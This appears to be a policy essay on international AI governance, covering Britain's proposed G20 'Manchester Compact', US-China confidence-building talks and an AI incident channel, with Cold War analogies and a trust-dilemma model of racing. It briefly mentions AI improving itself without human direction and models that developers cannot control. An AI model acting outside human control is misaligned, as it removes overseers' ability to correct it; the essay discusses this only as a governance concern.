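Britain wants an agreement among more countries. On November 30 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin improving itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

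No country has signed the compact yet, so it does not limit anyone. Its subjects are promising because they include disclosure and independent checks, which the Trump-Xi agreements lack. The G20 would also give countries such as Brazil and India a say in rules that the United States and China might otherwise write alone. But the G20 has no inspectors and works by consensus, and Trump's hostility to global regulation makes a weak text more likely than a strict one.

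Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). There is a reasonable case for this, because a law in one medium-sized country can't stop companies elsewhere. But every government could end up waiting for the others. Britain could still pass rules on its own police, army and intelligence agencies, which would reduce the danger of misuse whatever the G20 decided.

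### Preventing a crisis and slowing a race

Lonergan thinks it is more useful to judge the US-China dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and make each more transparent to the other, in the hope of reducing tension and avoiding accidental escalation. She argues that they are not arms control, since they have no enforcement or verification and wouldn't restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of AI power between them. She uses the Cold War as a guide but warns that AI and today's politics bring new difficulties as well as opportunities.

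The Cold War record supports her distinction, because better communication made the arms race less likely to end in an accidental war but did little to slow it. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, one of Khrushchev's messages took nearly 12 hours to reach Washington in readable form. The superpowers set up a direct line the next year. In 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship by mistake, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft were only going to help the ship. That probably removed a dangerous source of confusion. But between 1963 and 1986, the Soviet nuclear stockpile grew from about 4,000 to about 40,000 warheads.

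Sceptics can reply that a line is useless if nobody answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China had also suspended several military talks in 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. Beijing has tended to treat such contacts as a favour it can withdraw during a dispute, which is when they matter most. An AI channel could fail the same way, particularly if the incident involved Taiwan.

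The former State Department expert who wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations more broadly doubts that Beijing will make or keep robust commitments on AI safety. This is a strong objection to a pact that would let China gain by cheating. It matters less for an incident channel, because a country gives up little by answering a call and could prevent a war. Even an unreliable channel is worth having if officials don't depend on it.

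Some Chinese officials have objected for nearly the opposite reason, comparing crisis arrangements to a seat belt that encourages a driver to speed. Applied to AI, the worry is that leaders who believe they can contain an accident will be more willing to rush. Similarly, in the model by Stafford and his co-authors, making a technology safer can lead a state to deploy something it would otherwise have held back. There is no evidence that the incident channel has had this effect, and it is probably too modest to reassure anyone that much.

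Confidence-building could slow a race indirectly if the countries are in a trust dilemma. In the earlier example with a 20% risk of disaster, a state holds back only if it is at least 50% sure that its rival will too. Talks that raised its confidence from 45% to 55% would change its choice, but talks that raised it from 10% to 20% would not. In a prisoner's dilemma, the state would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

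The dialogue could build that kind of confidence only if officials discussed how fast each side is developing AI and what would persuade it to slow down. The published agenda covers only "risks and benefits". Even good talks about accidents would leave much of the danger in place, because developers might still be unable to control their models even when the two governments are talking.
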